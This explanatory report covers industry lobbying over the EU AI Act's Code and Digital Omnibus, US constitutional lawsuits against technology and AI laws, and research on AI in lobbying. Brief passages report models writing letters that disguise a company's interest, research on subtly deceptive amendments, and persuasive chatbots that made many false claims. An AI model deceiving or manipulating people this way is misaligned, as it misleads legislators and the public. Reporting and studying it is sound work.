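The Commission had also hired consultants with industry ties to help with the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 while working on the project. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they could have affected which arguments the drafters noticed, but the investigation did not trace any clause to them.

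### What changed between drafts

The third draft made a change that Google and Microsoft had both asked governments to support, in identical wording. It moved "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the second draft's list of systemic risks, which developers had to assess, to the list of additional risks, which they only had to consider.

The drafters could also have reached this result on their own. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, but much older and simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants. Eight current and former MEPs rejected that reading. In a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that elected legislators had agreed on. The final Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear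 weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as compulsory risks.

Companies fought hardest over copyright. Early drafts required developers to check whether datasets they obtained from others respected copyright. Google and Microsoft objected that this would force them to prove their innocence. The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final Code has five copyright measures, as EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, and none requires the check. Writers' groups had wanted more disclosure because authors can't sue a company for training on their books if they can't find out whether it did.

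Because the Code was voluntary, companies could also threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist made that threat during the drafting, and Google expressed doubts. A civil society participant said the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU added pressure with a letter opposing the Code.

The Code appeared in July 2025, two months late. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, and so did OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The concessions therefore failed to win over Meta, which had complained most loudly, though they may have persuaded Google to sign. Meta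 is still bound by the Act, so its refusal harmed the public less than refusing to join a purely voluntary scheme would have.

### Asking for more time

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares what companies asked for with what the Commission proposed. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted at least 12 months between the publication of technical standards and the start of the duties. CCIA, another trade association, made a similar request. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. More than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

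The Commission refused to grant a delay that month, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But on 19 November it proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the package in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| What companies asked for | Commission's proposal | Final law |
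|---|---|---|
| Start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards exist (DigitalEurope) | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Pause the whole Act (Meta) | No | No |
| Stop registering systems that companies have judged not to be high-risk (DigitalEurope, Dot Europe) | Yes | No, but companies file less information |
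| Let companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias in all AI systems (Google) | Yes | Yes, where strictly necessary |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise companies and approve their products. Both problems were real. Without the standards, for instance, a company that sells software for screening job applicants would have had to meet a legal requirement for accuracy with no agreed way to measure it.

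Industry had some part in the standards being late. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that the standards are written by private organisations that industry has historically dominated. Companies therefore had influence over work that they benefited from delaying. That is a bad arrangement, but it does not show that anyone deliberately slowed the work. Companies also did not control how quickly governments set up their supervisors.

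Missing standards also do not fully explain the dates in the final law. Under the Commission's proposal, if it had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that everything was ready, the rules for hiring systems would have started six months later, in July. Under the final law they start in December, the latest date the Commission had proposed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that Parliament and the Council rejected the flexible start in favour of certainty. The fixed date also has a disadvantage for companies, because their duties will now begin even if the standards are still missing.

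Part of the delay's effect is permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from most of the rules for years. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from launch.

Companies probably influenced both the decision to delay and the length of the delay, but some postponement was likely without them. Their influence on the sensitive data rule is easier to trace. Google had asked for permission covering "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the final law extends the permission to other AI systems and models. This extension does not necessarily harm the public, since a company can hardly find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. But privacy groups fear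 that companies will collect more sensitive data than they need.

The Commission adopted the industry's position on registration, but the legislators reversed that decision. Without the database, outsiders could not easily have found out which companies had used the filter to exempt themselves.

### What the Omnibus tightened

The same law added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. They can also cover a general-purpose image model if users can predictably make such images with it and its developer has not taken reasonable precautions. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

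The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can now investigate and fine companies over most AI products they build on their own models. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover would owe up to €5 million a day. These powers make the rules harder to ignore, though large developers may prefer one supervisor in Brussels to 27 national ones.

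The bans dealt with an abuse that voters understood and disliked, so few politicians had a reason to oppose them. A narrower definition of "safety component" in the same law attracted much less attention. It exempts AI used only for convenience or efficiency from the high-risk rules for regulated products, unless its failure would endanger someone. The exemption may be sensible, but quiet lobbying tends to work best on technical changes like this.

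Frontier developers gained less from the Omnibus than companies that sell AI for hiring, policing or medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, and the companies that had signed the Code still had to follow it.

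## Free-speech and other constitutional lawsuits against technology laws

A majority of European legislators had to agree before the Digital Omnibus could postpone parts of the AI Act. In the United States, a company can sometimes get a similar delay from a single judge by arguing that a law violates the Constitution. Most of these lawsuits have challenged laws on social media and children. The most frequent plaintiff is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. AI developers now use the same arguments against state AI laws.

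### How a lawsuit suspends a law

A challenger must first establish standing by showing that the law injures it, that the official it has sued is connected with the injury, and that a court order would help. It does not have to break the law and wait for a fine if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI established such a threat because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone.

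The challenger must then pass the four-part test for a preliminary injunction. In free-speech cases, the challenger's chance of winning usually determines whether the court grants the injunction, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm.

A challenger's chance of success depends heavily on how strictly the court examines the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech for its subject or message, so the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech without regard to content gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. A ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. would get intermediate scrutiny, while a ban on political messages from loudspeakers would get strict scrutiny and probably fail. If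 a law does not restrict speech at all, the state needs only a rational reason for it.

Companies often prefer a facial challenge, a lawsuit against a law as a whole rather than just its application to one party. A successful challenge can strike down the law for everyone, and the challenger does not have to reveal much about its own business.

An injunction that blocks a law during a lawsuit can be worth more to the companies challenging it than the final judgment. Suppose a law would cost a group of companies $100 million a year for ten years, and a final judgment takes four years. If the companies must obey the law until then and have a 25 per cent chance of winning, the lawsuit is worth $150 million to them on average, a quarter of the $600 million they would save in the last six years. An injunction that lasts until the judgment saves them $400 million even if they then lose. The state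 usually cannot make up for those four years without enforcement.

### Four Supreme Court decisions

Two Supreme Court rulings in 2011 gave technology companies a strong basis for arguing that many rules about data or software were really rules about speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing. It reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The court applied the ordinary free-speech rules to the new medium and found that the state had not shown that the games caused harm.

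*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) had a more mixed result. Florida and Texas had limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it makes such choices, but it set aside both appeals courts' rulings because neither court had considered everything the laws covered, which might include email or payment apps. Anyone who asks a court to strike down a whole law (a facial challenge) must now establish every kind of activity it regulates, then show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. *Far From a Punt* (Iorio, 2024) called this a huge blow to a strategy of seeking "the broadest possible relief from regulation based on nothing more than vibes". Iorio is a lawyer at EPIC, which files briefs against NetChoice, but later rulings have largely supported her view. In Florida,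 the challengers gathered more evidence and amended their complaint, and the case was still heading for trial in June 2026, five years after the first injunction.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law aimed to keep children from material they had no right to see and burdened adults only incidentally. WUSF (2025) notes that a Mississippi law went much further, requiring all users of common social media sites to verify their ages. The ruling did not settle whether states could impose that broader requirement.

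### The California design code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It applies to online services that children are likely to use and regulates how those services handle children's data. Fines run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A service with 200,000 Californian children could owe $500 million for one negligent violation, so few companies would want to violate the law first and challenge it in court later.

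NetChoice sued in December 2022, and a federal judge blocked the whole act in September 2023, before it took effect. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the block on a major requirement that companies write reports on the risks their services posed to children. The court thought this requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions. It sent most of the rest back to the lower court because the judge had not applied *Moody*.

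NetChoice then made a new argument that a company could tell whether children were likely to use its service only by looking at the service's content, so the definition of who had to comply made the entire act a regulation of content. The judge agreed and blocked the whole act again in March 2025.

A year later, the Ninth Circuit rejected the theory in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The act's definition lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, and any one is enough. Some concern content, such as cartoons, but others depend only on how many users are children. California suggested that the act might therefore cover ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps regardless of what they published. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and barely addressed these examples, so the court could not compare the act's lawful and unlawful applications. The judges acknowledged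 that listing every affected service might be unrealistic, but said NetChoice had chosen the harder kind of lawsuit.

The court also lifted the block on a rule about estimating users' ages. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children, so the judges were not convinced that the rule restricted speech. But they kept the block on four rules about children's data and a ban on manipulative design. These rules used phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being without saying whether that included lost sleep or hurt feelings. The state borrowed the phrase "best interests of children" from family law, where a judge studies one child's circumstances, but a company would have had to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

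Both sides presented the ruling as a success. NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked, counting the four data rules and the design ban. The law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) also notes that several of the act's most consequential provisions remain blocked. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting California, says in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026) that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attacks. Both are right, because the court left most of the challenged provisions blocked but largely rejected NetChoice's legal theory, which would have made many technology laws vulnerable.

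The practical result favoured the companies more than the legal reasoning did. The act was due to take effect in July 2024, but by March 2026, after more than two and a half years of injunctions and appeals, the courts had not reached a final judgment. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected that even the provisions the court had revived might stay unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to pause enforcement temporarily when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the first appeal.

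### NetChoice's wins and reversals

NetChoice filed ten new cases in 2025 and obtained four permanent injunctions, according to its own review of the year (NetChoice, 2025). Three blocked age-check or parental-consent laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana. The fourth blocked a Maryland rule that stopped companies from telling customers that a digital advertising tax had raised their prices. The Maryland case shows that these lawsuits can protect the public, since the state had tried to hide the effect of its own tax.

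NetChoice also lost important cases that year. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports that no justice dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured blocking it immediately. The following month the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's limits on addictive feeds for children. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) explains that NetChoice had again failed to meet *Moody*'s test.

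Appeals courts became less favourable to the industry in 2026. In June the Sixth Circuit reversed the permanent injunction against Ohio's law requiring parental consent for social media users under 16 (ABC News, *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law requiring parental consent for most app downloads while lawsuits continued (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). In October the Eleventh Circuit lifted injunctions against social media laws in Georgia and Florida (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* and *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*).

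Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt and oppose these laws, attribute the change to *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. They think technology companies were wrong to stay out of that case to avoid defending pornography.

NetChoice has still won some cases since then. In April 2026, a judge in Arkansas blocked the state's second attempt at an age-check law (Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*). In late August, an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law (MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026)). In another case, a challenger won without relying on free speech. The Fifth Circuit kept a block on a Texas rule that platforms must monitor and filter content because the rule conflicted with Section 230 (Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026)). That federal statute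 protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Companies can sometimes delay complying with a law even after losing an appeal. Ohio's law was due to take effect in January 2024, but a judge blocked it that month. After Ohio won its appeal, the appeals court put its ruling on hold in August 2026 so that NetChoice could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (MLex's *NetChoice gets time to seek Supreme Court review* (2026)). By then the companies had avoided the law for 31 months.

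### Whether a model's output is speech

Free-speech law limits AI regulation only where a rule restricts speech. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that they were speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

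Developers can cite *Sorrell* for the principle that producing information is speech, and *Brown* for the principle that a new medium gets the usual protection. People also have a right to read things regardless of who or what wrote them, and it would be dangerous to let a state freely ban chatbots from criticising its governor. The main counterargument is that free speech protects human expression, and nobody at a developer chooses or even sees most of what a chatbot writes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody* when she asked whether a platform would still be making its own expressive choice if it let an AI model decide which posts were hateful.

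xAI went further in its lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports its claim that developing a model is itself an "expressive act". On this theory, Colorado would have forced xAI to change its training data and instructions to match the state's views on fairness and race, and the law should have faced strict scrutiny. If courts accepted the theory in full, almost any rule about training a model would be suspect.

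Even then, many frontier safety rules would be easy to defend. A duty to protect model weights from theft does not restrict what anyone says. A rule against AI agents breaking into other people's computers regulates conduct, as burglary law does. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a teenager about self-harm is more vulnerable to challenge, because it depends on the content of the conversation. The age checks in Adam's Law, California's 2026 statute on children and chatbots, might survive under *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. But that case concerned sexual material that children had no right to see, and most chatbot output does not fall into that category.

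A facial challenge might be easier to bring against a frontier AI law than against the design code. The design code covers an unknown number of apps of every kind, while California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on a few large developers. A challenger could describe all of those developers to a judge, but it would still have to show that the law restricted their speech.

### Compelled safety disclosures

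The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on disclosure, and the Constitution also limits a state's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe "no legal fees", and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention that they might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. This test is much easier for a state to meet than strict scrutiny.

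The Ninth Circuit refused to apply that test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court thought this forced the companies to take positions on disputed political questions, so it applied strict scrutiny and ruled that X would probably win. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those parts of the law.

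Under these precedents, a state can probably require a developer to disclose how many operations it used to train a model, which safety tests it ran and whether an incident occurred. It is less clear whether a state can make a developer publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk, because the Ninth Circuit blocked the design code's requirement for risk reports as compelled opinion. A state could answer that those reports concerned content children might see, whereas testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen measures what a product can do. The developer could reply that such help consists of words. One point in SB 53's favour is that it lets each company write its own safety framework, so the state dictates the topics but not the conclusions.

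xAI's lawsuit against California will help to settle these questions. The law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the company's free-speech claim and its claims under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. One of these was that the law took its property by exposing trade secrets.

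In March, a judge refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company would probably win. Like NetChoice, xAI had given the court too little detail about how the law would affect actual products. A company that is trying to protect its secrets can be reluctant to supply such detail.

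xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, sided with California in July. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that states should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

### The Justice Department and interstate commerce

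xAI filed its Colorado lawsuit on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join it 15 days later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention in a case against state AI rules. It followed President Trump's order to challenge such laws in court.

xAI made a free-speech claim, but the Justice Department relied on the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department alleged that Colorado made developers discriminate by race and sex to prevent unequal results, while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument does not threaten the frontier safety laws, which have no provisions about race or sex.

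Colorado replaced the law five weeks after xAI's filing, before a judge had decided either claim. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a court-approved pause in enforcement and says the replacement bill dropped mandatory bias audits and moved the start date from June 2026 to January 2027.

Another objection in the executive order is that states regulate conduct beyond their borders. This objection rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate trade and use to strike down state laws that obstruct that trade. The doctrine became much less useful to companies in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and almost all the farmers affected were in other states. The court rejected the idea that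 a state law is generally invalid because it changes how people elsewhere do business, and said the doctrine is mainly aimed at discrimination against out-of-state competitors.

California's frontier law does not favour local companies, since many of the developers it regulates have their headquarters in the state. A developer can still argue that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. It might say that it cannot easily train a separate model for California, but the pork producers lost with a similar argument about separating their pigs. NetChoice also invoked the doctrine against the design code, and the trial judge found that this challenge was unlikely to succeed, partly because the parties had said so little about it.

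### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Free-speech law can also protect a company when the government punishes it for its safety rules. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After the company refused Hegseth's final demand in February, he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days.

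Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in late March. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* quotes her calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In the order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the department had not considered less intrusive measures, which it was required to do. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

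Anthropic lost in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court refused in April to suspend the second designation. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The military could therefore still exclude Claude under that law, even though Anthropic had shown in a different court that the government had punished it for its opinions.

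### Lawsuits to stop AI development

States and nonprofit groups have also gone to court to restrain AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

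On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They are suing under a state unfair competition law that lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including AI that improves itself and systems that hack other people's computers. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

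Much of the evidence comes from the companies' leaders. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". AI executives have stated their fears in public, whereas the plaintiffs against the cigarette makers needed leaked and subpoenaed documents to show what executives privately believed.

The nonprofits also need standing to sue. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a similar claim under the state's unfair competition law in 2023, but the US Supreme Court took a narrow view of such claims in 2024, which is a good reason to sue in state court.

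They face larger problems on the merits. California's law on catastrophic AI risk requires plans and reports but does not forbid development, and a judge may hesitate to impose a ban that legislators did not choose. The companies could also use xAI's theory as a defence. If developing a model is an expressive act, an order against it would restrain speech in advance, which American courts almost never allow. The hacking claim is stronger, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal, but it would support a much narrower order than a general halt.

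No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by mid-November. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit that makes the opposite complaint about the companies, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development.

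## What AI can do in lobbying, legal drafting and litigation

NetChoice and xAI both lost important rulings in March 2026 because they had not shown the judges in enough detail how a law would affect real products. Lawyers would need a long time to document the effects on hundreds of apps, and software that reads quickly could make that work much cheaper. Lobbying involves many similar tasks. Researchers have measured how well AI does some of this work, but they have mostly tested tasks with clear right answers, which often don't determine whether a bill passes.

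### Finding relevant bills and predicting votes

A company has to notice a bill before it can influence it, and bills are easy to miss when many states are legislating on AI at once. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained software to tell which American bills had attracted lobbyists. The software was right 78 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent for heavily lobbied bills.

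*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) reported the first well-known test of a large language model in lobbying. Nay gave an OpenAI model from late 2022 the title and summary of a bill and a company's description of its own business, and asked whether the bill might affect the company. The model answered correctly in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9 per cent, or about 20 fewer correct answers. The improvement over the preceding OpenAI model, which scored 52.2 per cent, was more impressive than the score itself. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests of legal reasoning, later included the same task.

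Models are much better now, and Nay expected accuracy to rise if a company also gave them internal information about its plans. They can probably do this job well by now. But Nay compared the model only with a simple baseline, so the test does not show how it compares with an experienced lobbyist.

We lack good public measurements of how well current models predict legislators' votes. A useful test would cover only close votes, because party membership already predicts many of the others. Recorded votes can also be poor training data, because they don't always reflect legislators' views. For example, Ted Cruz voted to delete his own moratorium on state AI laws, so a model given only that vote would classify him as an opponent of the moratorium.

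### Drafting amendments

Nay also had the model write letters asking for changes to bills. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill that would make Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The letter supported the negotiations, although they could have reduced the company's income. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and fewer restrictions, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The new letter disguised the company's interest. It still praised the bill, but asked Medicare to take the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing into account when it negotiated.

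*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) built a larger dataset for testing amendments that quietly favour a company. It matched 936 bills with companies they might affect, but left out any bill longer than 600 tokens, or about a page. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act ran to 269 pages, and in a bill that long, the effect of one clause can depend on a definition many pages away.

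Neither project compared a model with the lawyers who draft legislation professionally. Drafting the text may also be easier than getting it adopted. California's legislature fixed the shutdown rule in SB 1047 by adding the words "controlled by a developer". A model could well suggest those words, but a company still needs someone in the legislature willing to add them.

### Letters to legislators

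Legislators treat letters from constituents as a sign of what voters care about, partly because writing one takes effort. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a machine could imitate these letters, and describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write letters from the left and the right on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing. They used these as examples to have GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

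Legislators answered emails written by GPT-3 almost as often as those written by students, with a difference of about 2 percentage points. The response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health, but GPT-3's was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few of GPT-3's emails contained obvious mistakes, such as one signed "Rebecca Johnson" in which the writer claimed to be a single father.

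A reply shows that an office believed an email was real, but not that the email changed anyone's vote. The students were also not professional lobbyists. Still, the experiment establishes that even a 2020 model could write believable constituent mail, and later models make fewer mistakes in writing it. If offices start to assume that most of their mail is artificial, they may stop reading it. That would hurt ordinary citizens more than companies, whose lobbyists can ask for a meeting.

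### Comments on agency rules

People were faking public comments on agency rules before language models could write such comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed changing its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers treat all traffic equally. Brookings reports that a campaign posing as a grassroots movement submitted more than 8 million comments against net neutrality, while a single college student used a script to submit 7 million in favour. The fraud was easy to detect because only 6 per cent of the 21.7 million comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent. A language model could have made it harder to detect by wording every comment differently.

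Agencies pay attention to comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used AI models to match 42.3 million comments on American federal rules from 2016 to 2026 with the final texts. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency then modified, the agency adopted the comment's wording in 11 per cent of cases. For provisions the agency added, the figure was 26 per cent.

These percentages overstate the influence of comments. They leave out provisions the agency left unchanged, which outnumbered modified ones by more than six to one. Two commenters may also have suggested the same wording, or the agency may have thought of it independently. An earlier study of 854 rules, cited by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

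Spangher and colleagues also had language models comment on 558 real proposals and compared their comments with those people had written. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, matched the style of human comments well, but only 18 per cent of its claims made the same point as a human comment on the same proposal. The models commented on nearly every provision, whereas people concentrated on the few that affected them. Only 5 per cent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 per cent of people's claims. Most models agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions.

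This is poor performance for a tool meant to represent the public, but it is weaker evidence of how well AI would work in lobbying. A company would tell the model what to argue and supply its own data, and originality might be an advantage. Stronger models than GPT-5 have appeared since, and the researchers gave it little time to reason. They did not measure whether agencies adopt machine-written suggestions as readily as human ones, which would matter most to a company.

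### How too much information can capture an agency

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can gain control of a rule by giving the agency more technical material than anyone else can handle, which she calls information capture. A company loses little by raising another point, but the agency's staff must spend time on it because they have to answer significant comments. Consumer groups and small charities cannot afford to check thousands of pages, so they stop taking part. The agency is then left with the industry's information and lawyers, and may favour the industry even if nobody has been bribed or persuaded.

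Suppose an agency has ten analysts who can each deal with 20 technical points a day. If companies raise 4,000 points, the analysts need 20 working days. If AI lets the companies raise 40,000 points at the same cost, the analysts need 200 working days, which is most of a year. The companies gain that delay even if the agency eventually rejects every point. Agencies can also use AI to sort comments, so the outcome also depends on how good the agencies' tools are.

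The evidence that industry already overwhelms agencies with arguments is mixed. Spangher and colleagues found that 63 per cent of industry comments dealt mainly with economic costs and 67 per cent of law firms' comments dealt mainly with legal questions, while individuals raised a much wider range of concerns. They regard this pattern as confirming Wagner's theory. Because agencies are obliged to address costs and legal authority, the pattern shows that industry knows which arguments an agency must answer. It does not show that agencies were overwhelmed, because a company can choose its arguments well without submitting too many.

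Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. Comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture an agency.

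That is good evidence against the assumption that AI companies supply most of the science in these proceedings. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which is about volume, because the comparison held comment length constant and left out mass campaigns. Trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave much of the technical argument to their associations. AI is making it much easier to produce large amounts of plausible technical text, so past comments may be a poor guide to future ones.

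### Persuading the public

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no such conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points in a conversation of about nine minutes. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI.

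Facts and evidence, or at least claims that sounded like them, persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to their values. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Combining the most effective methods would move people by an estimated 16 points, or 26 for those who initially disagreed, and about 30 per cent of the factual claims would be wrong.

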